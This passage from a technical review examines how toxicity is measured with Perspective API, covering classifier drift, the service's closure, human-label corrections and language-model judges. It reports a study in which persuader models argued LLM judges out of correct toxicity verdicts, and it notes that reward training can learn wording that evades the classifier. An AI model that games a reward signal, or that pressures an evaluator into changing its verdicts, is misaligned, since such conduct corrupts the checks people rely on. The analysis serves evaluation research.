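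Human annotators labelled the comments, which came from a Jigsaw competition. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it so, and as non-toxic if none did. In 2026, Surana and colleagues reused the original helper models and also traced them to Jigsaw's comments. *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (2024), which follows the same set-up, describes the comments as human-annotated. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore wrong on this point. They may have been thinking of DAPT, a rival method in the original paper, which retrains the main model on the 2% of web documents with the lowest Perspective scores.

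The two kinds of training pass on different errors. A system trained on Perspective's scores can inherit both the raters' mistakes and any that the classifier added. The helpers in DExperts could learn only from the annotators' judgements and the choice of comments. Like Perspective, they might associate identity terms with abuse, but they could not inherit a fault peculiar to Perspective's model. It is still fair to call DExperts partly circular, because the training labels and the judge are both based on Jigsaw's approach to annotation.

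By Perspective's scores, DExperts cut GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 52% to 13%, while DAPT reached only 36%. DAPT did worse even though its loop was more direct, so using the judge's own scores for training does not guarantee a better result. People comparing pairs of continuations also rated DExperts less toxic than every rival, though by smaller margins than the scores might suggest. They rated it less toxic than GPT-2 about ten percentage points more often than the reverse.

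### Perspective as a reward

The circularity is strongest when developers train a model to get low toxicity scores from the classifier. A filter removes documents from the training data once, while a reward lets the model learn, by generating new text, which wording lowers the score. That could include both less toxic wording and toxic wording that the classifier misses.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses Perspective scores as a training signal. The method sorts GPT-2's continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts into five groups by Perspective score and puts a group marker in front of each one. GPT-2 then trains on the marked texts, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Afterwards the developers give it the marker for the least toxic group, it writes more text of that kind, and the cycle repeats with the new continuations.

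Quark's evaluation compares several forms of the loop, including PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that received the same reward. The last column comes from people who compared pairs of continuations and could also call them equal:

| Method | Source of the toxicity signal | Toxicity probability | Quark judged less toxic / other method judged less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 52.0% | 21% / 7% |
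| DAPT | Text selected by Perspective | 36.0% | 12% / 12% |
| DExperts | Human labels | 12.8% | 14% / 10% |
| PPO | Perspective as reward | 4.4% | 12% / 12% |
| Quark | Perspective as reward | 3.5% | – |

Human raters confirmed that Quark made GPT-2 less toxic, but their ratings give much weaker evidence that it outperformed other methods. Perspective's toxicity figure for DAPT is ten times as high as for Quark, yet raters preferred each equally often on these prompts. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the alternatives, but the rounded figures do not show this for DAPT or PPO. Raters did prefer Quark to every alternative on a second set of prompts, taken from creative writing.

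The ties do not show that Perspective's ranking is wrong. Under the formula for 25 outputs, a toxicity probability of 36% corresponds to about 1.8% of single continuations scoring at least 0.5, and 3.5% corresponds to about 0.14%. The true rates will be somewhat higher if some prompts are riskier than others. Someone comparing single continuations would therefore rarely see a clearly toxic one from either method. The tenfold difference may be real, but the evidence for it comes from the classifier that was used as Quark's reward.

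For the same reason, Quark's comparison with PPO is fairer than its comparison with DExperts. PPO and Quark were both trained on Perspective scores, so both could have fit its weaknesses, whereas DExperts was trained on human labels and then scored by Perspective.

Another of Lu and colleagues' experiments shows how a reward can improve while the text gets worse. When they trained only on the least toxic group, toxicity probability on their validation prompts fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but a measure of variety in two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and fluency also got worse. They detected this because they measured more than toxicity. They also acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases, and cite this as one reason for their human evaluation.

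Google's PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, may contain a similar loop. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), an audit of the model, reports that Google's technical report mentions using Perspective scores in training. The auditors scored 12,700 texts with Perspective and found that the scores correlated with PaLM 2's own safety ratings. They suggest that these poorly calibrated ratings may stem from Perspective.

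That is possible, but two accurate systems would also agree. The comparison is also incomplete, because PaLM 2 returned no text for prompts it had flagged as highly unsafe. The evidence would be stronger if PaLM 2 repeated mistakes distinctive of Perspective.

### How common are these loops?

Hartmann and colleagues call filtering with Perspective a common step in preparing training text, and cite reports from Google and DeepMind and a related system at Cohere. Their survey includes 29 papers on filtering, which shows that researchers often used Perspective this way. It is less clear that such filtering shaped the best-known models. Longpre and colleagues' 2023 overview of 17 such models lists only Google's LaMDA as using a classifier to filter out toxicity. Others used simpler methods, such as the word list behind T5, or no toxicity filter. Hartmann and colleagues' company examples date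 from 2021 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about how developers filter training text today.

Perspective's role as judge has lasted longer. In their replication of DExperts, Surana and colleagues used it to grade one continuation per prompt, and the share of safe outputs on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 95.8% to 100%. This is an easier test than the original, in which Liu and colleagues generated 25 outputs per prompt. With helper models of the same size, they reported an 11.8% chance that at least one of the 25 would be toxic, which implies that at least 0.5% of single outputs had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. At that rate, a sample of 300 outputs would contain no failures about a fifth of the time. A result of 100% therefore does not show that DExperts has eliminated even the toxicity that Perspective can detect.

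*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that had tested more than 50 language models. One of its tests gives models 946 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective had identified as toxic, then uses Perspective to grade the answers at a threshold of 0.5. The platform doesn't train the models, and Perspective may not have been used in their earlier training either. But the prompts are skewed towards the open abuse that Perspective detects, and a politely worded hateful answer can pass.

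In aiXamine, Deniz and colleagues generally choose datasets whose risk categories match those of each judge, to make the judge more accurate. That is sensible for the cases a judge was built to handle, but it also means the test omits harms outside the judge's categories.

Using several judges limits how much any one judge's errors can distort a score. Perspective supplies one of six tests in aiXamine's "safety and alignment" score, and the other judges include OpenAI's moderation endpoint and three versions of Llama Guard. But averaging does not make close rankings reliable. ChatGPT-4o scored 96.93 on this measure and DeepSeek Chat 96.88. If the six tests count equally, different verdicts from Perspective on only three of DeepSeek's 946 answers could reverse their order.

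## Labels after the classifier is updated or withdrawn

Comparing two systems by their Perspective scores assumes that the same version of Perspective scored both. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, so this assumption was often false. If texts scoring above 0.5 are labelled toxic, a text whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after retraining no longer counts as toxic, even though its wording is the same.

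The toxicity model had gone through at least five versions by 2018, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposes standard fact sheets for machine-learning models, compared the first with the fifth. Users could not choose a version, so every request went to the current one. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but warned that it could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice. They then measured how much such updates had affected published research.

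### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues scored RealToxicityPrompts before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again:

| | Published scores | 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Whole sentences below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Whole sentences from 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
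| Whole sentences from 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| Whole sentences from 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper's text reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in its table give 46%. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, so by the table's counts roughly 10,300 must have moved the other way. Half of the sentences originally scored at least 0.5, but only a quarter did by 2023. Scores for Perspective's other attributes also changed, and the distribution of threat scores shifted about twice as far as that of toxicity scores.

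These counts probably exaggerate how much more lenient Perspective had become, because Gehman and colleagues had chosen the sentences by their old scores. Suppose a million sentences include 10,000 toxic ones, and a classifier flags 80% of the toxic sentences and 1% of the others. It flags 8,000 toxic sentences and 9,900 harmless ones. A new classifier with the same error rates but unrelated errors would flag just as many sentences in the whole collection, but only about 6,500 of the 17,900 that the old classifier flagged, a fall of 64%.

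Two versions of Perspective surely share many errors, so the real effect must be smaller than in this example. But it is in the same direction, and it helps explain why so few prompts moved up. The dataset contains many of the old model's false alarms but few of its misses, which were scattered among millions of low-scoring sentences. In a random sample of web text, the share labelled toxic may have changed much less.

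### Comparisons with older results

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmark that adds new models over time. In one of its tests, each model writes five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. HELM scored a model's outputs when the model was added and did not update the scores afterwards. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old and covered 37 models, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs.

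On toxic prompts, the share of outputs that Perspective flagged changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. At least 11 models therefore moved only because other models' scores had changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd (the least toxic model ranks first) as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed at 9.6%. Results for the most recently added models did not change, as expected if updates to Perspective caused the changes.

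The 21 models from 15th to 35th place all had shares between 7.8% and 10.7%. If about a fifth of the prompts were toxic, as in the full dataset, each share has a standard error of roughly 0.9 percentage points. Many of these models were therefore too close to rank reliably, even with an unchanged classifier. Drift is worse than chance variation in one respect, because it tends to favour models that Perspective scored later. The models with the lowest toxicity stayed near the top.

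Drift can also distort comparisons when researchers copy older methods' results from earlier papers. UDDIA, a 2022 method for reducing toxicity and social bias in a language model's output, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months after the paper was accepted and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large difference.

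The UDDIA paper took its figures for rival methods from the 2021 DExperts paper. If Perspective's scores fall over time, a new method will appear to beat older ones even if it is no better. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs, every method's figures changed. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity looked somewhat worse relative to the others, and DAPT, one of the rivals, looked better. UDDIA's relative position barely changed on two other measures, so the rescoring is evidence that the comparison was distorted, but not that the paper's claim was false. The Quark paper may have had the same problem, since its figures for GPT-2 and DAPT match those in the DExperts paper, published a year earlier.

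### Old prompt labels with new output scores

Rescoring the outputs is not enough if the prompts keep their old labels. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many took these labels from the 2020 dataset while scoring their models' outputs with the current version of Perspective. Nearly half of the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 were no longer toxic according to that version. Milder prompts tend to lead to milder continuations, so the models looked safer on toxic prompts than they would have with up-to-date labels.

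Suppose a test has 20 toxic prompts and 80 non-toxic ones. Ten of the toxic prompts lead to outputs with an average score of 0.8, and the other ten, which are milder, to an average of 0.5. The non-toxic prompts lead to an average of 0.3. The average is then 0.65 for the toxic group and 0.30 for the non-toxic group. If the current classifier relabels the ten milder prompts as non-toxic, these averages rise to 0.80 and 0.32, although the outputs and their scores have not changed.

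In the HELM data, text-curie-001's share of toxic outputs on toxic prompts fell from 10.7% to 9.0% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs but kept the old prompt labels. When they relabelled the prompts as well, the share rose to 12.8%. By the figures in their table, the model would then rank about 27th, so even its move to 23rd place depended partly on outdated prompt labels.

### Did the updates improve the labels?

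Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, such as its early bias against identity terms. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* shows that the fifth version treats these terms more evenly than the first. Leaving the first version in place would have made scores comparable over time but preserved a known bias.

Many of the changes in RealToxicityPrompts also look like corrections. These are some of the prompts whose scores changed most:

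| Subject of the prompt | Published score | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|
| Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Arthropods | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Developing an "IoT" (internet-connected) product | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Shovelling "metric fucktons" of dog poop | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| "Assloads" of animated shorts | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The first three were obvious false positives ("semen" is Indonesian for cement). The last two suggest that the newer model had learned to recognise swearwords inside longer words, and so produced new false positives on harmless swearing.

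The byte-reading transformer that Jigsaw introduced in 2021 could explain this. Lees and colleagues tested it on English comments with letters replaced by symbols or vowels deleted, and it outperformed every model they compared it with at every level of disguise. But some bias remained, and in their tests with artificial sentences, the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" still caused false alarms.

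The examples in the table come from the ten largest changes in each direction, so they do not show how many of the roughly 10,300 downward moves were corrections. People would have to read a random sample of those prompts to find out. Some of the moves may only reflect a change of scale. If retraining lowered every score but kept the texts in the same order, a lower threshold would restore the old category. To test this, a researcher could take the 21,744 prompts with the highest new scores and check how many were in the original toxic group.

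Results from different versions of a classifier are not comparable, even if every change was an improvement. Suppose a 2020 paper reports that 20% of one chatbot's replies are toxic, and a 2023 paper reports 12% for another. The second chatbot may be better, or the newer classifier may have wrongly flagged fewer replies. A better classifier is a good reason to rescore the first chatbot's replies rather than compare the published figures.

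### Changes in the tool and changes in opinion

People's views of what is offensive also change, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified retraining. A text's score could therefore fall because people now find the text less offensive, or only because the model changed. A change of opinion is hardly plausible for the sentence about the football club, but it might be for a prompt about sex or race.

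Pozzobon and colleagues used the same texts throughout, so their results show that Perspective's scores changed, but not why. Measuring a change in opinion requires human raters. Researchers could give the same texts and instructions to comparable groups of raters in different years and compare the ratings. If the ratings don't differ, a change in Perspective's scores comes from the tool.

Classifier updates matter most for studies of trends. If a researcher scores a forum's comments each year as they appear, and the toxic share falls from 5% to 3%, the users may have become more polite, or Jigsaw may have retrained the model. Scoring all the comments in one batch removes most of the effect of model updates. It also applies a single year's standard to every comment, so a word that became a slur halfway through the period counts the same at the beginning as at the end.

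### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw told Perspective's online user group that it would close the service. On 8 January 2026, qixils copied the message to GitHub in *Add Perspective API* (2026), and the announcement was on Perspective's website the same day.

Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved, that there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and that its mission is moving on to new challenges. It gives no usage figures to support the claim about demand. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

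In February 2026, Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or larger quotas. Existing users can keep sending texts to Perspective until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service, though it mentions other tools inspired by Perspective.

The closure removes the main remedy for drift. Pozzobon and colleagues had advised researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. They also wanted benchmarks like HELM to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever a model was added, to reveal any change in the classifier. From January 2027 outsiders will be unable to rescore texts with Perspective, leaving them no way to check published scores or add a new model to an old ranking on equal terms.

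### The archive of scores

Hartmann and colleagues preserved what they could by collecting 77 public datasets and benchmarks and sending their texts to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Perspective scored 5.9 million of the about 6.16 million records. Most of the rest were in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. A third of the scored records come from Civil Comments, and the archive also covers RealToxicityPrompts, ToxicChat and HateDay.

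Each record in the archive contains the language, the time of the request, scores for toxicity and five other attributes, and an identifier that links the scores to the original dataset. The archive leaves out the texts, partly because some datasets restrict access to them. Users have to get the texts from the original sources, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on millions of texts, or to see how a different threshold would change a category. They can also study how RealToxicityPrompts scores drifted over six years by comparing the original scores, the 2023 scores made public in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, and the 2026 scores.

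The archive has no scores for texts outside it, such as a future chatbot's replies. Someone could train a new model to imitate the archived scores and test it on records held back from training. But after the closure, nobody could check whether the model matched Perspective on new slang or a new kind of text. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

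The archive also doesn't recover the labels behind older studies. A paper from 2021 that published its conclusions but not its scores used a version of Perspective that had probably changed by 2026. Perspective does not disclose its version, so the archive's only substitute is the time of each request. If Jigsaw updated the model during the three months of scoring, the archive mixes two versions. Two of the German datasets allow a partial check because they appear twice, from separate public releases that Hartmann and colleagues scored independently. If the two sets of requests were far enough apart in time, different scores for the same text would suggest an update.

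Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on score distributions. Jigsaw had already published datasets, research papers and some code, but it promised nothing further in its closure notice and appears to have released none of the requested material by early December 2026. Researchers could use the final model to score new texts after the closure, but they would need the version that Gehman and colleagues used to reproduce the labels of 2020.

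## Human labels, statistical correction and language-model judges

Replacing Perspective with a new classifier will not help much unless researchers can check the new one against a separate standard. For toxicity, that standard mostly has to be human judgement, since Jigsaw's definition refers to how readers react to a comment. But readers' reactions differ systematically.

### Which raters?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States about their beliefs and had them all rate the same 15 posts. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African-American English and five were racist towards Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and so did conservatives (−0.37). Conservatives and people with traditional values found swearing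 more offensive, though these correlations were weaker (0.17 and 0.25).

The same rater can therefore be lenient about racism and strict about swearing, so adjusting for each rater's general strictness would not remove the disagreement. Raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, while the two groups' ratings of posts in African-American English did not differ detectably. A racially balanced panel could still lean heavily towards one set of beliefs.

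Kumar and colleagues' survey, described earlier, also found large differences between groups of raters, which a majority vote hides. Suppose a group makes up 15% of raters, and 80% of its members find a post toxic, compared with 35% of everyone else. About 42% of all raters will find the post toxic, so a large panel will label it non-toxic, and the dataset won't show that most of the group disagreed. With small panels, the label also depends on who happens to be chosen. If half of all readers find a post toxic, a panel of three is equally likely to label it toxic or non-toxic, and the dataset won't distinguish that majority label from a unanimous one.

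Sap and colleagues call majority votes inadequate and suggest modelling the spread of ratings instead. A dataset would record, for example, that 42% of raters objected to a post, with separate figures for each group, and researchers would test how well a system predicts those shares. Jigsaw partly did this, because its labels were shares of raters, but it published too little about the raters for outsiders to interpret those shares. A share of 0.5 could mean that everyone was unsure about a post, or that two groups disagreed completely.

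Estimating shares also requires more raters. With five raters, a share near one half has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and reducing that to five points takes 100 raters.

In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, Sap and colleagues checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs, and 0.17 with the ratings of people low in such beliefs. This is thin evidence for the researchers' suggestion that Perspective underestimates such posts in much the same way as the first group. The difference could be chance (p = 0.056), and a correlation cannot show underestimation, because it stays the same if every score drops by the same amount. Sap and colleagues describe the comparison as a pilot.

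### Test cases with known answers

Another option is to write texts whose labels hardly anyone disputes. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 sets of short English texts, each testing one ability of a hate speech classifier. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen sets contain hateful texts. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it.

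Five trained annotators checked each text, and their agreement was almost perfect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). Röttger and colleagues dropped every text on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with others built from the same templates, which left 3,728 texts. These labels were made without any classifier, so testing a classifier against them is not circular.

In December 2020, the team tested Perspective's identity-attack score at a threshold of 0.5. These are some of the results:

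| Type of text | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 98.0% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Positive statements about a group | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6% |
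| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8% |

Perspective's overall accuracy was 76.6%, which says little, because a rule that flagged everything would have scored 68.8%. The separate tests are much more useful. They suggest that Perspective reacted to hateful phrases even when the rest of the sentence rejected them. (The good result on swearing does not contradict Perspective's many false alarms on friendly profanity. Those came from the toxicity score, and Röttger and colleagues used the identity-attack score.)

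A good result on one of these tests only shows that a classifier lacks one weakness. Röttger and colleagues made most of the texts by filling in templates for seven groups, so the 133 cases of negated hate, for example, probably represent only 19 different sentences. They also left out humour, because they wanted clear answers and their interviewees could not agree on it. Researchers still need to know how ratings vary for contested texts like these.

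*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages. It omits reclaimed slurs, which Perspective handled badly, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

### Correcting a classifier's total

A researcher can estimate how much of a real collection is toxic by combining a classifier's labels for the whole collection with human labels for a random sample. Test cases cannot provide this estimate. Suppose a classifier flags 12.0% of 100,000 comments. In a random sample of 1,000, the classifier flags 12.4% and people flag 6.5%, so it overstates toxicity in the sample by 5.9 percentage points. Subtracting this from 12.0% gives a corrected estimate of 6.1% for the whole collection.

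Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method, though survey statisticians had long used the same correction for averages. If $f$ is the classifier's verdict (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic), $Y$ the human one, $N$ the number of comments with only a machine label and $n$ the number in the human-labelled sample, the estimate is

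$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

where $\tilde X_i$ are the comments without human labels and $X_j$ those with them. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

With a large $N$, the width depends almost entirely on $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$, the variance of the classifier's errors in the sample.

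The correction removes the classifier's bias but does not always beat the human labels on their own. Suppose the classifier and the human raters both flag 45 of the 1,000 comments in the sample. The classifier then raises 79 false alarms and misses 20 toxic comments, and the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 12.0% | ±0.2 |
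| Human sample alone | 6.5% | ±1.5 |
| Corrected total | 6.1% | ±1.9 |
| Corrected total with an adjusted weight | 6.4% | ±1.4 |

The classifier's own figure looks the most precise but is the furthest off. The corrected total is sound, but less precise than an estimate that ignores the classifier. With these totals, the corrected figure would be more precise only if the classifier missed at most two of the 65 toxic comments.

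*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adjusting the weight given to the classifier. The estimate is the human figure of 6.5% plus the weight times the difference between 12.0% and 12.4%. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. The best weight here is about 0.34, which makes the estimate from 1,000 human labels about as precise as one from 1,260 human labels alone.

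That gain is small for a classifier that agrees with people on 90% of the comments, but its kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is only 0.43. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a kappa of about 0.6 or more. At 0.6, 100 human labels become worth roughly 150.

The method makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, but the human-labelled comments must be a random sample of the collection, and researchers must not have trained or tuned the classifier on them. The same version of the classifier must score both the sample and the remaining comments, since otherwise the errors measured on the sample would be those of a different model. The method also treats the human labels as correct.

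It is also possible to work from the classifier's recall $r$ and the share $f$ of harmless texts that it flags. If it flags a share $q$ of the collection, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies when such a correction gives more precise results than human labels alone. This depends on the two error rates and the true share. The formula can use error rates from an earlier test set, even one with many more toxic texts, but only if those rates hold in the new collection. In the example, the formula gives 5.8%, but the estimate would fall to 4.3% if $f$ were one percentage point higher.

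### Why high scores are not enough

The correction fails if people read only the comments that score high, which researchers may be tempted to arrange because most comments are harmless. In the example, people would agree with about 36% of the classifier's flags, so a sample of flagged comments would suggest that the classifier overstates toxicity by 64 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12.0% gives a toxic share of −52%.

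Multiplying 12.0% by 36% avoids the absurd answer and gives 4.4%. But that figure leaves out the toxic comments the classifier missed, which are almost a third of the total.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) explain in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that a sample can favour high-scoring texts and still be sound, as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose researchers label 500 of the 12,000 flagged comments and 500 of the 88,000 others, and find 181 toxic comments in the flagged sample and 11 in the other. Each of the 181 stands for 24 comments and each of the 11 for 176, so the estimate is about 6,280 toxic comments, or 6.3% of the total. Without these weights, the estimate would be 19%.

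If the low-scoring comments had no chance of being selected, no weighting could correct for their absence, because a sample without them contains no information about what the classifier missed.

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, gives each text a corrected value:

$$\tilde Y = \hat g + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - \hat g)$$

Here $\hat g$ is a prediction of the human label from the classifier's verdict and other information, $\pi$ is the text's chance of being selected for human labelling, and $R$ is 1 if people labelled it and 0 if not. If people labelled an unflagged comment toxic when its prediction was 0.02, it would get a value of about 172. That makes no sense as a label for one comment, but averages and regressions based on these values are correct. The correction therefore fixes conclusions about a collection but doesn't change the wrong labels in the dataset.

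The team tested this on 500 texts from a toxicity dataset, with the open language model Flan-UL2 as the labeller. The model's labels were only 57% accurate, and the share of toxic texts estimated from them was off by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction removed the bias. But the corrected estimate still had a typical error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone, so adding the model's labels barely improved it.

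### When errors distort a relationship

Researchers often want to know how toxicity relates to another variable, such as how many likes a comment gets. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) tested how much Perspective's errors affect the answers to such questions. In November 2022, they used Perspective to score 448,000 comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, which includes human toxicity labels.

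Perspective's accuracy was 92%, and the paper reports an F1 of 0.79. That F1 looks too high, because at that accuracy it would require about 15% of the comments to be toxic, and the real share is nearer 11%. Perspective wrongly flagged comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity more often than other comments, although the correlation was only 0.12.

That was enough to change the findings. In a model that predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure, likes had a small negative effect when Perspective's labels were used but no detectable relationship with toxicity when human labels were used. In a model that instead predicted identity disclosure from toxicity and likes, a direct relationship between likes and disclosure did not show up with Perspective's labels, though it was there.

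Classification errors can produce misleading effects, although many researchers assume that errors only weaken relationships and that any effect they find must therefore be real. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that this assumption holds for random errors in a simple regression with one explanatory variable, but not in general. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

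Their correction uses a human-labelled sample to model how the chance of a flag depends on the true label and the other variables. For a comment without a human label, it uses both possible labels, weighting each by its probability. It was the only one of the four correction methods they compared that worked in all four simulated situations, but it depends on a correctly specified model of the errors.

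They advise researchers to analyse the human labels first, since these may be enough, and to report results with and without correction. They reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers, of which 85% reported measures such as precision or recall but only one corrected for errors.

All these methods correct towards the human labels. If Jigsaw's raters missed a coded insult, the corrected figures will omit it too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to allow for human error when the error rates are known, but its method assumes that human and machine errors are independent given the true label. A classifier trained on similar raters' labels will often violate that assumption because it shares their errors.

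### OpenAI's endpoint, guard models and language-model judges

Statistical correction works with any labeller, so researchers can keep using the method after Perspective closes. The quality of Perspective's replacement mainly affects how many human labels they save.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is the service most similar to Perspective API, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that using it would again make researchers dependent on a company's model. OpenAI can change the model at will, and the endpoint missed much harmful text in the tests described earlier.

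Researchers can avoid that dependence by keeping a fixed copy of a guard model such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt then decides what counts as harm.

A general language model given a text and a written policy can do the same job, and researchers call such a model a language-model judge. How well its labels agree with people's depends heavily on the task. In the studies described earlier, recent models did fairly well on sets of images but did poorly at sorting tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate.

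Tufa and colleagues report that GPT-4, given a written definition of toxicity, had a precision and recall of 0.08 on Reddit comments. This result deserves little weight. Flagging comments at random would have had a precision of 0.13. Their precision and recall for GPT-4 are also identical in several languages, which suggests a mistake in the calculation.

There is less direct evidence on bias between groups. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, was less susceptible to gender and race bias than to bias from an answer's length or position. But the benchmark is not about toxicity. To find out whether a judge penalises harmless posts about gay people, researchers need to swap identity terms and compare verdicts, as the 2024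 audit did for commercial classifiers.

### Do the verdicts stay the same?

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks, including whether ToxiGen statements are toxic. The researchers made changes that should not matter, such as repeating the question, adding a random string or swapping the order of two arguments. Depending on the model, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed.

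They then challenged the verdicts for up to ten turns. Some challenges followed a script, for example one claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. Others came from a second language model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. On ToxiGen, the scripts changed 14% to 25% of yes-or-no verdicts, and the second model changed 69%.

The paper's summary reports that scripted challenges changed 25% to 71% of verdicts across all tasks. That range seems to cover only the false claim about reviewers, on yes-or-no tasks. Other scripts changed as few as 2% of verdicts.

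The 2% to 9% figure is more relevant to labelling a dataset, because nobody challenges the judge's verdicts during labelling. It may also be too high for ordinary text, because the researchers chose borderline items. The challenges matter more if a platform lets users, or software acting for them, appeal a verdict.

Among successful challenges, 56% to 63% of the scripted ones and 70% of the adaptive persuader's moved the judge away from the correct label. The researchers conclude that the judges changed their verdicts more from readiness to give in than from accurate reassessment. But a judge that changed yes-or-no verdicts at random would produce a similar pattern. If it started out right on 60% of items, 60% of its changes would be for the worse. The results still show that arguing with these judges rarely improves their labels.

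Verdicts were least stable on items where the nine models initially disagreed, so researchers can use that disagreement to easily find texts that people should read. People also need to read some of the texts on which all the models agree, because those texts will include the errors that the models share.

### Do judges favour related models?

*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, lists "self-enhancement bias" among the faults of language-model judges, meaning a tendency to prefer their own output. In a toxicity test, this could make a chatbot look safer when its own model grades it. The same could happen without favouritism, because a model that has learned to treat a coded insult as harmless may both write the insult and rate it as non-toxic.

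*Jagged Judges* has related evidence about persuasion. These are the shares of verdicts that each persuader changed:

| Persuader | Judge is the same model | Judge is from the same company | Judge is from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seems especially easy to persuade with its own arguments, and Grok 4.1 Reasoning seems especially hard to persuade with its own. But the columns also contain different judges, and Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the hardest of the nine to persuade overall, so its 19% may reflect that general resistance rather than anything about its own arguments. A fairer comparison would keep the judge the same and change only the persuader.

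### When a language model writes, labels and grades

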